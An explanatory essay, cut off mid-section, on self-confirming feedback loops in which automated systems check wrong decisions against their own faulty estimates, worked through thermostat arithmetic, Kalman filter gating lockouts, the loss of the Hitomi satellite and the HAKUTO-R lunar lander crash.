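# Self-confirming feedback loops: how automated systems verify wrong decisions against a distorted picture of the world

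## What does it mean for an automated system to confirm its own wrong decision?

In a self-confirming feedback loop, an automated system acts on a wrong estimate of the world and then uses that same estimate to judge the result. The result looks correct, even though the real error remains or gets worse. Such loops can arise wherever a system measures something, acts on the measurement and measures again, as heating systems, autopilots and software that learns from the results of its own decisions all do. Most of the vocabulary for describing them comes from control engineering, the study of how to steer machines and processes by feedback. A household thermostat illustrates the problem.

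### The parts of a loop

*An Introduction to Feedback* (Martin, 1997) describes feedback as a chain of causes that comes back to affect its starting point, and illustrates it with a cold spell in a house. When the temperature falls, people put on sweaters, but the sweaters don't affect the temperature, so that chain is open. The fall in temperature also sets off a closed loop, in which the thermostat starts the furnace, the furnace heats the radiators, the radiators warm the room, and the warmer room shuts the furnace off again.

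In a thermostat's feedback loop, the state is the set of facts about the controlled system that matter for what it does next, here the temperature of the room. A sensor responds to the state and produces a reading. A sensor model turns the reading into a claim about the state; in a thermostat, this is only a calibration that converts electrical resistance to degrees. An estimator combines that claim with earlier ones into a current estimate. A simple thermostat hardly has an estimator, since it treats the latest reading as correct, but more elaborate systems do. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) includes a diagram of one standard design, which puts a Kalman filter (an estimator that weighs each new reading against a prediction) between the process and the controller. The controller compares the estimate with a target and chooses an action, and an actuator, such as a heater, carries it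 out.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reduces how an automated system works to a repeating cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which sensing includes measuring what the previous intervention did. Every feedback system does this, but it is also the weak point, because the sensor that prompted the action usually also supplies the evidence on whether it worked.

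Negative feedback works against a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating down in a warm room. Positive feedback adds to a change. In Martin's example, the more bacteria a flask holds, the more are born. They double every half hour, so 100 cells become 25,600 in four hours. "Positive" and "negative" here don't mean good and bad. A self-confirming loop can form in either kind of feedback, and one forms easily in a thermostat, a textbook case of negative feedback.

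### A thermostat that reads three degrees high

A thermostat is set to 20 °C, but its sensor reads 3 degrees too high. When the room is at 14 °C, the display reads 17 °C and the heating comes on. When the room reaches 17 °C, the display reads 20 °C. The displayed error, which is the target minus the reading, is now zero, although the room is 3 degrees too cold. The thermostat then keeps the room at 17 °C by switching the heating on below that temperature and off above it, exactly as well as it would have kept the room at 20 °C with an accurate sensor. A false equilibrium is a resting point like this one, where the system's own check shows that the state is correct although it is wrong.

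A better controller makes the fault harder to see. *Feedback control systems*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd, gives the arithmetic for a loop at rest. Let P be the warming that one unit of heating produces, C the heating that the controller adds for each degree of displayed error, and L = PC the loop gain, a measure of how strongly the loop responds. A sensor error of d then shifts the true temperature by −L/(1+L)·d. The reading is the true temperature plus d, so it ends up only d/(1+L) away from the target, a gap that shrinks as L grows. The table applies this to the thermostat, with d = 3 and a base level of heating that would hold the room at exactly 20 if the controller added no correction.

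| Loop gain L | True room temperature | Displayed temperature | Size of true error | Size of displayed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 20.00 | 23.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 21.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 17.27 | 20.27 | 2.73 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 17.03 | 20.03 | 2.97 | 0.03 |

The error on the display and the error in the room always add up to 3, so raising the gain reduces the display error and increases the room error. With no feedback, the whole error is visible on the display and does no harm.

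Many controllers go beyond a high gain and keep adjusting the action as long as any displayed error remains, which engineers call integral action. Åström gives a short proof that if such a loop settles, it settles with zero error, because any other error would keep changing the action. This error is the one the controller computes from its reading, so if the faulty thermostat settles, it displays 20.00 while the room is at 17.00.

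Designers still have good reason to want high gain. In Boyd's example, an electric heater must bring a plate to 150 °F. If the surroundings are 5 °F colder than the designer assumed, a heater running at a precomputed power leaves the plate 5 °F too cold, while feedback with a gain of 10 cuts the error to 0.45 °F. The lecture notes for MIT's *Principles of Automatic Control* distinguish the actual error from the error inside the control system, and they show that reducing the effect of outside disturbances conflicts with reducing the effect of sensor errors. The share of a disturbance that reaches the output and the share of a sensor error that reaches it must sum to one. Designers usually compromise by making the system follow slow signals closely and ignore fast ones, since sensor noise is mostly fast. This works for noise, but a sensor that always reads 3 degrees high has a constant error,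 the slowest possible signal, so almost all of it reaches the output.

The same effect appears in a simulated building. In *Study on Sensor Fault-Tolerant Control for Central Air-Conditioning Systems Using Bayesian Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) added 2 °C to the reading of one thermostat in a model of a Chicago office building in summer. The cooling system responded to the false reading by cooling the room from 26.00 to 24.86 °C, a change in the direction the arithmetic predicts but smaller than the full 2 degrees.

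*BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) tests ways to detect a faulty sensor in a control loop. It uses a year of simulated minute-by-minute data from an air-handling unit whose supply-air sensor read 2 or 4 °C too high or too low. The faulty sensor's readings stayed in their normal range because the control loop kept driving them back there. One check, based on energy balance, compares the temperature of the mixed air with the temperature expected from blending outdoor and returning air. It scored between 0.33 and 0.53, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance. The faulty sensor does not appear in that equation, and the controller's compensation shifted both sides of it together. A model trained to predict each sensor's reading from the others scored 0.9992 or better.

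The fault changed how the sensors' readings related to each other. The correlation between supply-air and mixed-air temperature was −0.33 in the healthy system, −0.74 with the sensor reading 2 degrees high, and +0.86 with it reading 2 degrees low. The data are simulated and the faults were all constant offsets, so the near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the method works. The more instructive result is that the energy-balance check missed the fault even though it did not use the faulty reading.

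### Three conditions

The thermostat suggests a working definition. A loop is self-confirming when all of these hold:

1. A wrong estimate of the state drives the action.
2. The check on the action uses the same estimate, or something computed from it.
3. Evidence that could contradict the estimate is missing from the check, or the system rejects it, or the action itself has shaped it.

The thermostat meets the last condition because it has only one sensor. Contradicting evidence is available, from a second thermometer or a person shivering on the sofa, but it never reaches the thermostat. In other systems, the evidence arrives but the estimator discards it, as when a filter treats a correct reading as a fault because it is too far from the predicted one. In still others, the system's action determines what evidence will exist.

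A broken sensor does not by itself create a self-confirming feedback loop. *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis Method for AHU Using 1-D CNN* distinguishes sensors that feed an air-handling unit's controller from sensors that only monitor the unit. A fault in a monitoring sensor affects that sensor's output but not the regulation, so the system takes no action based on the wrong value.

A fault in the controlling sensor does not necessarily confirm itself either. *Decentralized Thermal Control of Buildings (2021)* simulates a zone whose sensor wrongly records 0 °C. The controller heats that zone at maximum capacity. It also overheats the neighbouring zones in its group, because its model predicts that they are losing a great deal of heat to the supposedly freezing one. This does more damage than the thermostat did. But the displayed error never reaches zero, and a reading that stays at 0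 °C under full heating is evidence of a dead sensor. An engineer would quickly find this fault in the system's own records, which would show no such evidence of a 3-degree offset.

Microphone howl is pure positive feedback, with no wrong estimate involved. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and sends it round again, and the volume rises until the amplifier overloads, as The Open University's *Positive and negative feedback* describes. Everyone present can hear the failure, but the microphone captures the sound in the room correctly. Chin and colleagues therefore class howl as a failure of decision-making, and bias and distortion as failures of sensing.

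Ordinary oscillation also falls outside the definition. *Development of FDD-ON (2026)*, a catalogue of faults in heating and ventilation systems, lists "hunting", in which an actuator repeatedly overcorrects in both directions instead of settling at its target. A heater with a long delay can behave this way even when every reading is accurate. The displayed error oscillates too, so the system's own check reveals the problem.

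*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of robots and vehicles run by learned models, defines a silent failure as a case where the system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world and keeps running. This is broader than the definition above because it does not require the check to use the same estimate as the decision. For example, a robot that drives confidently into a pallet is failing silently until it hits the pallet, but if a bumper switch then stops it, the loop has not confirmed the wrong decision.

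The definition also doesn't imply that the harm is large. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 building zones over 30 days, with a controller that boosts ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million, and compared it with an ideal controller that had access to the true concentration. When the sensors drifted at eight times the nominal rate, the two controllers' decisions differed 7% of the time, and air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed.

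Two features of the set-up help to explain this result. First, the boost was weak. Leaving it off for the whole month raised the share of time above the threshold only from 41.3% to 48.2%, so a wrong decision could do little harm. Second, the drift was random, and at the nominal rate needless boosts (1.31% of decisions) and missed ones (1.29%) nearly balanced. A steady offset would push every decision the same way, so the errors would not cancel. Still, the result suggests that not every wrong estimate does serious harm.

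### Errors that settle, drift or run away

The thermostat's error stays at 3 degrees because each reading is new and has the same fault. Many systems build each estimate on the one before. A robot that tracks its position by adding every movement to its last known position carries old errors forward with it. A simple recursion describes what can happen:

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + d

Here e(t) is the true error of the estimate at step t, g is the factor by which the old error carries over into the next estimate, and d is the new error added at each step. Outside corrections, such as recognising a landmark, push g below 1. Actions that make the next estimate worse raise g. For example, a robot steering by a wrong position may enter places that its map covers badly, where it locates itself even less accurately.

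| Step | g = 0.5, d = 1 | g = 1, d = 1 | g = 1.2, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 5 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 6.19 |

With g = 0.5 and d = 1, the error settles at 2, because the half that disappears at each step then equals the 1 that is added. For any g between 0 and 1, the error settles at d/(1−g). The thermostat is the case g = 0, d = 3. If the system's own check indicates that all is correct once the error has settled, the system is in a false equilibrium.

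With g = 1, nothing removes the old error, so it grows by the same amount at every step, which is drift. With g = 1.2, the error grows even if no new error is added. It multiplies about sixfold in ten steps and 38-fold in twenty, which is runaway. Martin's bacteria grow in the same way, but by a factor of 2 instead of 1.2.

Settling and drifting are hard to tell apart in a short record. With g = 0.99 and d = 1, the error eventually settles at 100, but after ten steps it is 9.6, compared with 10 for true drift. Treating g and d as constant is a simplification, since both change with the circumstances in a real system. A runaway error also stops growing when some part of the system reaches its limit, as the overloaded amplifier does. The recursion tracks the true error, which only an observer with independent knowledge of the state can compute. It does not include the system's own check, which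 may read zero in every column of the table.

### When the sensor is not an instrument

The three conditions don't require a physical sensor. In robots, a neural network often turns raw signals into claims about the world, and those claims may go into a map that the robot consults later. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.95 metres to stop. A hidden pallet has cut the clearance it can rely on to 0.8 metres, but an out-of-date map shows the aisle as free. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle, and the low-level controller accepts the speed command if it treats the map as valid input. Both use the same wrong estimate, so the controller's approval adds no evidence that the aisle is clear.

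A database can also make a wrong decision look correct. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that measures demand only from its timetable app and cuts the routes that look little used. Elderly passengers seldom use the app, so they hardly appear in the data. Once a route is cut, no journeys on it can enter the records, so the next review will find no demand there.

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post, points out that a language model whose parameters never change still forms a closed loop if it stores text in memory and acts on it later. One commenter objected that a proper closed loop must also feed back an evaluation of how well the output served its goal. That evaluation matters for self-confirmation, because the trouble starts when it draws on the same stored text. Another commenter described a version of this problem in training. If a system checks new training text against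 facts it has already gathered, and one of those facts is false, it would filter out the text that could correct the error.

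## How can a state estimator shut out the readings that would correct it?

Unlike the faulty thermostat, aircraft, spacecraft and robots usually carry several sensors, and one of them may be giving correct readings while the vehicle acts on a wrong estimate. The estimator can give those readings so little weight that the estimate hardly moves, or discard them through a gate, a rule that drops any reading too far from the predicted one. Gates discarded correct readings before Japan lost an X-ray satellite in 2016 and a lunar lander in 2023, although a separate fault caused the final damage to the satellite.

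### How a Kalman filter weighs a reading

The Kalman filter is the standard estimator in navigation. *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), a guide for US Navy safety engineers, describes it as two processes, one that predicts and one that corrects the prediction. The simplest version tracks a single number, such as a drone's height.

The filter stores an estimate of the height and a variance P, which is the average squared error expected if the designer's assumptions are right. A P of 4 square metres means a typical error of 2 metres. In the prediction step, a model carries the estimate forward in time. If the model treats the height as constant, the estimate stays the same and P grows by Q, an allowance for whatever the model leaves out.

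In the correction step, a reading arrives whose random error has variance R. The innovation is the reading minus the reading that the filter predicted. If the errors in the two are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the innovation is

S = P + R

The filter then moves the estimate by a fraction K of the innovation, called the gain:

new estimate = old estimate + K × innovation

The error in the new estimate is (1 − K) times the old error plus K times the error in the reading. Its variance is therefore (1 − K)²P + K²R, which is smallest when

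K = P/(P + R)

With this gain, the variance falls to (1 − K)P. For example, if P is 4 and R is 1, K is 0.8. A reading 10 metres above the estimate then raises the estimate by 8 metres, and P falls to 0.8. In the earlier recursion for errors, an accepted reading sets the carry-over factor g to 1 − K, so old errors shrink more slowly as the gain falls and barely shrink at all when it is near zero.

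The formulas for P and K do not include the value of the reading, so P falls by the same amount whether the new reading matches the estimate or lies far from it. P is calculated from the designer's assumptions about the model and the sensor, and it can become very small while the real error is large.

*Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), a NASA handbook, warns in its foreword that engineers who use a filter without first checking its variances in detailed simulations may be overconfident in its estimates during a mission. The risk is greater with the extended Kalman filter, the version that most vehicles use. It replaces curved relationships, such as the one between a position and a measured angle, with straight-line approximations. These approximations can make the calculated variance fall faster than the real error. The handbook therefore recommends "underweighting",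 which reduces the influence of some readings on the filter.

### How the thousandth reading comes to count for 0.1%

Suppose the designer assumes the quantity never changes, so Q is zero, and the filter starts with no information. The first reading gets a weight of 1 and leaves P equal to R. The second gets a weight of 1/2 and leaves P at R/2. In general, the nth reading gets a weight of 1/n, so the thousandth counts for 0.1%. The filter is computing the average of all readings so far.

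This is the best possible method if the quantity is constant. But if the quantity jumps by 5 units after the thousandth reading, the next reading moves the estimate by only 0.005, and the filter needs another thousand readings to make up half the difference. By then, with R = 1, its calculated standard deviation is 0.022, while its actual error is 2.5, more than a hundred times larger.

A small Q prevents this. With Q = 0.01 and R = 1, the gain never falls below about 9.5%, and the filter covers half of the jump in about seven readings. However, the estimate is noisier when nothing has changed.

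Cantone and Chirkis show both sides of this trade-off. They gave a filter noisy readings from a vehicle that moved about 2 feet in 20 seconds, but the filter's model assumed the vehicle was parked. With Q = 0.001, the estimate was smooth but drifted steadily away from the true position. With Q = 1, it followed the readings almost exactly, including the noise, so the filter did nothing useful. Choosing Q means deciding in advance how wrong the model might be, which is hard for errors that nobody has thought of.

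### Why engineers use gates

So far the filter has used every reading. A single bad reading can therefore shift the estimate by any amount, because the correction is proportional to the innovation. In another of Cantone and Chirkis's experiments, the vehicle was parked at 1 foot. Ten noisy readings between 0.23 and 1.5 feet were followed by one of 10 feet, simulating a failed sensor. A plain average would have jumped from 0.85 to 1.68 feet. The filter's gate discarded the bad reading, so the estimate did not move.

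A common choice is the three-sigma gate, which discards a reading if its innovation is larger than 3√S. If the filter's assumptions hold, this wrongly discards only 0.27% of valid readings. When several readings arrive together, the filter combines their innovations into a single squared distance, adjusted for their variances and correlations, and compares it with a limit. To keep the 0.27% rate, the limit is 9 for one reading and about 12 for two.

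The extended Kalman filter needs a gate for a second reason. Its straight-line approximations are accurate only near the current estimate, and a very large correction would take the filter outside that region. Carpenter and D'Souza therefore call gating, or "editing", essential in these filters even if every sensor behaves exactly as specified, but unnecessary in a purely linear filter.

Gates often work as intended. *Under the Sand* (2021) describes a drone that searches for landmines with radar and must hold a steady height of a few metres. Its estimator combines the drone's built-in altitude with readings from a radar altimeter and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. During one flight over flat ground, the lidar gave invalid readings, and the estimator ignored them completely. The radar altimeter also gave a wrong height once, and the estimate moved only slowly towards it.

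A large innovation shows that the reading and the prediction disagree, but not which is wrong. Cantone and Chirkis describe the gate as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the current reading is valid. The test takes the prediction and its variance as given, so the gate treats every large disagreement as an error in the reading. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* notes that in a fast-changing situation, a filter can reject an otherwise accurate measurement because it arrives late.

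One of Cantone and Chirkis's experiments shows how this can preserve an early mistake. The vehicle was again parked at 1 foot, and the gate rejected any innovation larger than one standard deviation, which they point out is far too tight. The first two readings happened to be low, at 0.60 and 0.20 feet. Of the next eight, the gate admitted only two that were also low, 0.60 and 0.40, and rejected most of the evidence that would have corrected the estimate. If the readings have the variance used in the first experiment, the final estimate is about 0.45 feet, while the plain average of all ten readings is 0.96.

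### A lockout in numbers

A three-sigma gate can do the same after a sudden change. A filter that has averaged a thousand readings with R = 1 has P close to zero and S close to 1, so the gate discards any innovation larger than 3. If the true value then jumps by 5, a new reading passes only if its random error is below −2, which has a probability of 2.3%.

The few readings that pass the gate barely correct the estimate. Their noise hides most of the jump, so on average they show a change of 2.6 instead of 5. Each has a gain of about 0.1%, so it moves the estimate by less than 0.003. After another thousand readings, the estimate has moved by about 0.06, compared with 2.5 if there were no gate.

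What happens next depends on whether P grows while the gate is rejecting readings. In a properly designed filter, P grows because each prediction step adds Q and no accepted reading reduces P. The table uses Q = 0.01 and ignores readings that pass the gate by chance.

| Readings rejected | P | Largest innovation admitted | Gain if a reading passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
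| 100 | 1.00 | 4.24 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 1.50 | 4.74 | 0.60 |
| 178 | 1.78 | 5.00 | 0.64 |

After about 178 rejections, the gate admits an innovation of 5. By then the gain is 0.64, so the first accepted reading removes almost two-thirds of the error. Noise usually shortens the lockout, because some readings fall less than 5 from the estimate. There is an even chance that a reading passes within about 20 rejections, although the gain is then only about 0.17. If Q is zero, or if the software freezes P while it rejects readings, the lockout can last indefinitely.

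A long run of rejected readings is strong evidence that either the sensor or the estimate is wrong. If the estimate were right and the sensor working, three rejections in a row would have a probability of about one in 50 million. A simple gate can't use this evidence, because it tests each reading separately and keeps no record of the ones it has rejected.

### When the error grows faster than the gate

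A growing P is not always enough. The jump in the example happened once, but many errors keep increasing. Suppose a filter loses its sensor, and an unnoticed fault in its model adds 0.1 units of error at every step. With Q = 0.01 and R = 1, the error after 30 steps is 3.0 and the gate admits innovations up to 3.4, so a returning sensor can still correct the estimate. After 40 steps, the error is 4.0 and exceeds the limit of 3.5. After 100 steps, the error is 10 and the limit is only 4.2. The error grows in proportion to time, while the gate widens only with the square root of time, so a sensor that returns a little too late may never be able to correct the estimate.

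A filter that allows for an unknown drift rate avoids this, because the uncertainty from that rate also grows in proportion to time and the gate can widen with the error. The problem arises when the designer leaves out a force or bias, or describes it too confidently. Cantone and Chirkis give the example of a satellite whose filter does not account for extra drag when the upper atmosphere expands. The innovations grow until the filter rejects the measurements, and the estimate then continues uncorrected.

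Such lockouts are avoidable. According to Carpenter and D'Souza, NASA flew extended Kalman filters on dozens of missions in the Gemini and Apollo era and on more than a hundred Space Shuttle missions, and nobody ever attributed a failure to one, though this is NASA's own account of its record. The handbook recommends a command that forces the filter to accept a type of measurement even when the gate would reject it. NASA (2020) also advises that operators be able to reset the variance without changing the estimate, which would reopen a closed gate. Both measures require somebody to notice the lockout in time.

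### Hitomi: a still satellite that its own wheels set turning

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched the 2.7-tonne X-ray astronomy satellite Hitomi on 17 February 2016. The satellite broke up on 26 March, before regular observations began. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from telemetry and simulations.

Hitomi's control software needed the spacecraft's attitude, the direction it was facing, to point the telescopes. Gyroscopes measured how fast the spacecraft was turning, and the software added up these rates to find the angle. A small constant error in a gyroscope, called its bias, therefore produces an angle error that keeps growing. A star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns, measured the angle directly. A Kalman filter compared the two angles, estimated the gyroscope bias and subtracted it from later gyroscope readings.

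JAXA wanted to resume observing soon after each turn towards a new target, so the designers gave the filter a high gain when it restarted after a manoeuvre to help it settle quickly. As a side effect, the bias estimate briefly rose far above its true value. This had done no harm after earlier manoeuvres because star-tracker readings kept arriving and brought the estimate back down.

The star tracker had dropped out of its normal tracking mode, or marked its data as invalid, 19 times since launch, and JAXA had not finished adjusting its settings. According to JAXA's reconstruction, the star tracker began tracking at about 04:10 Japanese time on 26 March, the filter restarted, and the bias estimate shot up. The star tracker then stopped tracking almost at once. With no new readings to correct it, the bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour, when the true bias was about 0.3.

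Hitomi was not rotating, but the software subtracted a false bias of 21.7 degrees per hour from a gyroscope reading close to zero and calculated that the satellite was turning at about that speed in the opposite direction. To stop this imaginary rotation, the controller changed the speed of the reaction wheels, heavy flywheels that turn a satellite when they speed up or slow down. This made the satellite really rotate at about 22 degrees per hour. The gyroscope reading minus the false bias then came to zero, so the controller had nothing left to correct. The rotation rate had reached a false equilibrium like the thermostat's, while the error in the angle kept growing.

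At 21.7 degrees per hour, the angle error grows by 0.36 degrees a minute. The software discarded star-tracker readings that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree. If the error started near zero at 04:10, it passed this limit after 2 minutes and 46 seconds. The star tracker returned to tracking mode at 04:14, roughly a minute too late, when the error was about 1.4 degrees. From then on its readings were correct, but the software rejected them all.

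| Japanese time, 26 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:22 | Planned end of the manoeuvre, out of contact with the ground |
| about 04:10 | Filter restarts; star tracker drops out; bias estimate sticks at 21.7 degrees per hour |
| about 04:13 | Calculated angle error passes 1 degree |
| about 04:14 | Star tracker resumes; software rejects its readings |
| 05:49–06:02 | Ground contact shows abnormal attitude and reduced power |
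| 09:52–10:04 | Last contact; star-tracker readings still rejected |
| about 10:06–10:10 | Satellite switches to thruster control |
| about 10:37 | Satellite breaks up |

Telemetry from later that morning confirms the stuck bias estimate and the continuing rejection, but none survives from the minutes around 04:10. JAXA therefore inferred the star tracker's dropout from its earlier behaviour and from simulations, which reproduced the high bias estimate.

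The 1-degree gate was wide, at about 400 times the star tracker's accuracy of 8.8 arcseconds. JAXA gives two reasons for the rule: occasional noise could disturb the star tracker, and the gyroscope-based estimate was usually accurate for some time without it. The second reason depends on a correct bias estimate, and here the estimate was wrong. The limit stayed at 1 degree however long the rejection lasted, so the gate had no way to reopen by itself. Unlike the filter in the averaging example, which learned too slowly after a thousand readings, this one had a high gain and changed its bias estimate too readily. The gate then rejected the readings that would have corrected the estimate.

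Hitomi also had a sun sensor, which could have revealed the rotation. Its solar panels needed to face the Sun, and they normally stayed within 30 degrees of it. The software checked this angle but calculated the Sun's direction from the same wrong attitude estimate. The designers had decided against using the sun sensor because it measured accurately only up to 20 degrees, and they feared it would interrupt observations unnecessarily. They had also considered an automatic alarm for unused star tracker readings. They left this monitoring to ground staff instead, but nobody communicated the procedure properly.

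All three conditions for a self-confirming loop held. The false bias drove the wheels, the Sun-angle check used the same attitude estimate, and the software rejected the star tracker's readings. The drop in power was visible in telemetry from 05:49, more than four hours before the breakup. By the last contact, the panels were facing about 123 degrees away from the Sun.

### What destroyed Hitomi

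The slow rotation could not have torn the satellite apart, and the spin that did had a different cause. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second, roughly 25,000 times faster than the slow rotation.

While Hitomi turned, its wheels accumulated angular momentum. Magnetic coils were supposed to unload it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but that requires a correct estimate of the satellite's orientation, and the software's estimate was wrong. By the last contact, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to the limit of 120. Soon afterwards they passed the limit, and the software switched to safe hold, an emergency mode that uses thrusters to stop any rotation and then finds the Sun with the sun sensor.

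This check worked because the momentum in the wheels was a physical quantity that did not depend on the attitude estimate. The recovery failed because the thruster settings were wrong. On 25 February, an operator at a support company had prepared new settings and copied several negative numbers without converting them to the positive values the software required. The operator had never done the task before and had no manual for it. Nobody tested the result in the simulator, and JAXA sent the settings to the satellite on 28 February. In safe hold, these settings made the thrusters speed up the rotation they were supposed to stop.

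This second failure was a runaway, but it does not fit the definition of a self-confirming loop. The software had a wrong model of its thrusters, but as with microphone howl, nothing in JAXA's account suggests that the sensors hid the growing spin. Hitomi's loss shows that a lockout can disable a satellite's attitude control for hours, but it is weak evidence that a lockout alone would have destroyed the satellite. With correct thruster settings, Hitomi should have ended up spinning slowly with its panels towards the Sun until controllers on the ground sent commands.

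The lockout still mattered because it determined how the satellite detected the problem. According to JAXA, if a sun sensor with a wider view had triggered the alarm first, Hitomi would have switched to a safe mode that used its wheels, changed to backup equipment and reset the bias estimate. The faulty thruster settings would have remained on board, but that recovery would not have needed them.

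### HAKUTO-R: a lander that reached altitude zero 5 kilometres up

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, the Tokyo company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, in the Moon's Atlas crater. The lander estimated its altitude with an inertial measurement unit, which works out motion from measured accelerations and rotations, and a laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the ground. Company executives said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the two agreed for most of the descent.

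Then the lander crossed the crater's rim. The ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the measured altitude suddenly rose by the same amount. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) reports that the difference between the measured and estimated altitude was larger than the software allowed for. The rangefinder was working correctly, but the software treated the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's altitude data from then on.

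The rest of the descent went according to plan, but at the wrong height. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second and stood upright, as it should just before touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. Descending that distance at 1 metre per second would have taken about 83 minutes, and the lander ran out of fuel first and fell. A free fall from 5 kilometres in lunar gravity ends at about 127 metres per second, which fits the more than 100 metres per second that SpaceNews reports.

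The cliff accounts for only 3 of the 5 kilometres, and ispace doesn't explain the rest in its statement. Some of it may have come from errors that built up in the inertial estimate and went uncorrected once the software blocked the rangefinder.

This was close to the numerical example of a sudden jump. The lander's height above the ground did change abruptly, but the software assumed that such a change could only be a fault. It then used the wrong altitude both to control the descent and to conclude that the descent was complete. Every part of the landing that the software could check against its own estimate looked correct, and it no longer used the rangefinder, the only source of evidence that could have shown the error.

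Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said at the briefing that the gate was meant to protect the lander from a failed sensor. Draper, an American engineering company, supplied the software, but Ujiie accepted blame for the failure on ispace's behalf and linked the failure to the requirements ispace had set.

The designers had expected the lander to fly over flatter ground. The original landing site was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, and ispace changed the site after the main design review in February 2021. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports from the same briefing that ispace chose the Atlas site only a month before the launch in December 2022. The company had run many landing simulations with real terrain data, but mostly for the old site, and they did not prepare the software for the crater rim. Nobody had altered the gate, but its limit, which was reasonable over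 a plain, became dangerous at the new site.

More simulations of the new route would probably have exposed this problem, but a disagreement between two sources does not by itself show which one is wrong. Kelso (2026) draws on his experience as a Space Shuttle flight director and a manager of lunar lander development to argue, in *Landing is only the beginning*, that flight software must be able to isolate a faulty measurement and switch to another source. He warns that two sensors with the same weakness may give little protection. He adds that inertial navigation can carry a lander through a gap in other measurements, but that its accumulated uncertainty remains. After the crater rim, HAKUTO-R relied on inertial navigation as if that uncertainty did not matter.

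### The landers that followed

ispace promised changes to its software and wider simulations of the landing sequence. Its second lander, RESILIENCE, also crashed, on 6 June 2025, and again the lander lacked correct altitude information in time. The cause was different. ispace (2025) found that valid readings from the laser rangefinder had arrived late, so the lander could not slow down enough. The company ruled out the guidance software and an installation error, and concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected.

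*Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) describes a press conference at which company officials said that the software fixes made after the first crash had worked. The second flight is limited evidence for this, because its rangefinder gave valid readings too late to be much of a test of how the software treats a correct reading that disagrees sharply with its estimate. The second crash does support the original reason for having a gate, since it shows that a rangefinder can fail during a lunar landing. But a gate could not have saved RESILIENCE, because it can only remove bad readings and can't supply missing ones.

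After the second crash, ispace planned to reselect its landing sensors and expand its testing, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million) across its next two missions. Those missions have since changed. Aviation Week's *Ispace-U.S., Draper To End NASA CLPS Lunar Lander Partnership* reports that the company's American branch and Draper plan to end their joint NASA lander project. According to *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026), an article on the Japanese space-news site sorae, ispace has merged its two lander designs into a larger one called ULTRA, which passed its preliminary design review in November 2026 and is due to launch in 2028. The article covers the lander's new engine, mass and power supply, but does not describe how its software will handle rangefinder readings that differ from the estimated altitude.

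## Which accidents in aircraft, power plants and cars were self-confirming, and which were not?

Hitomi and HAKUTO-R had no crew, so once their software had rejected the correct readings, only controllers on Earth could have intervened. Airliners, power plants and test cars usually have people in charge, who may see or feel things that the automation does not use. The automation can therefore be caught in a self-confirming loop while the people still have evidence that it is wrong. Six well-known cases differ in whether they meet the three conditions for such a loop.

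| Case | Wrong estimate | What followed | Check | Self-confirming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Aircraft close to a stall | Automatic system pushed the nose down repeatedly | The same faulty sensor | Yes |
| XL Airways 888T, 2008 | Aircraft far from a stall | Automatic stall protection stayed off | Two frozen sensors that agreed | Yes, until a warning sounded |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Airspeed far too low | Autopilot disconnected | Comparison of several speeds | Not in the automation |
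| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Valve shut, enough water in the reactor | Operators reduced the cooling water | A lamp and a level gauge | Yes, but only through the operators |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Pedestrian out of the car's path | Car drove on | The same predicted path | For about four seconds |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Side impact, nobody under the car | Car pulled over | The same picture of its surroundings | Barely, since there was only one decision |

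### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and a correction that could not succeed

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wings lose much of their lift, which pilots call a stall. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high. It did so by trimming the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one.

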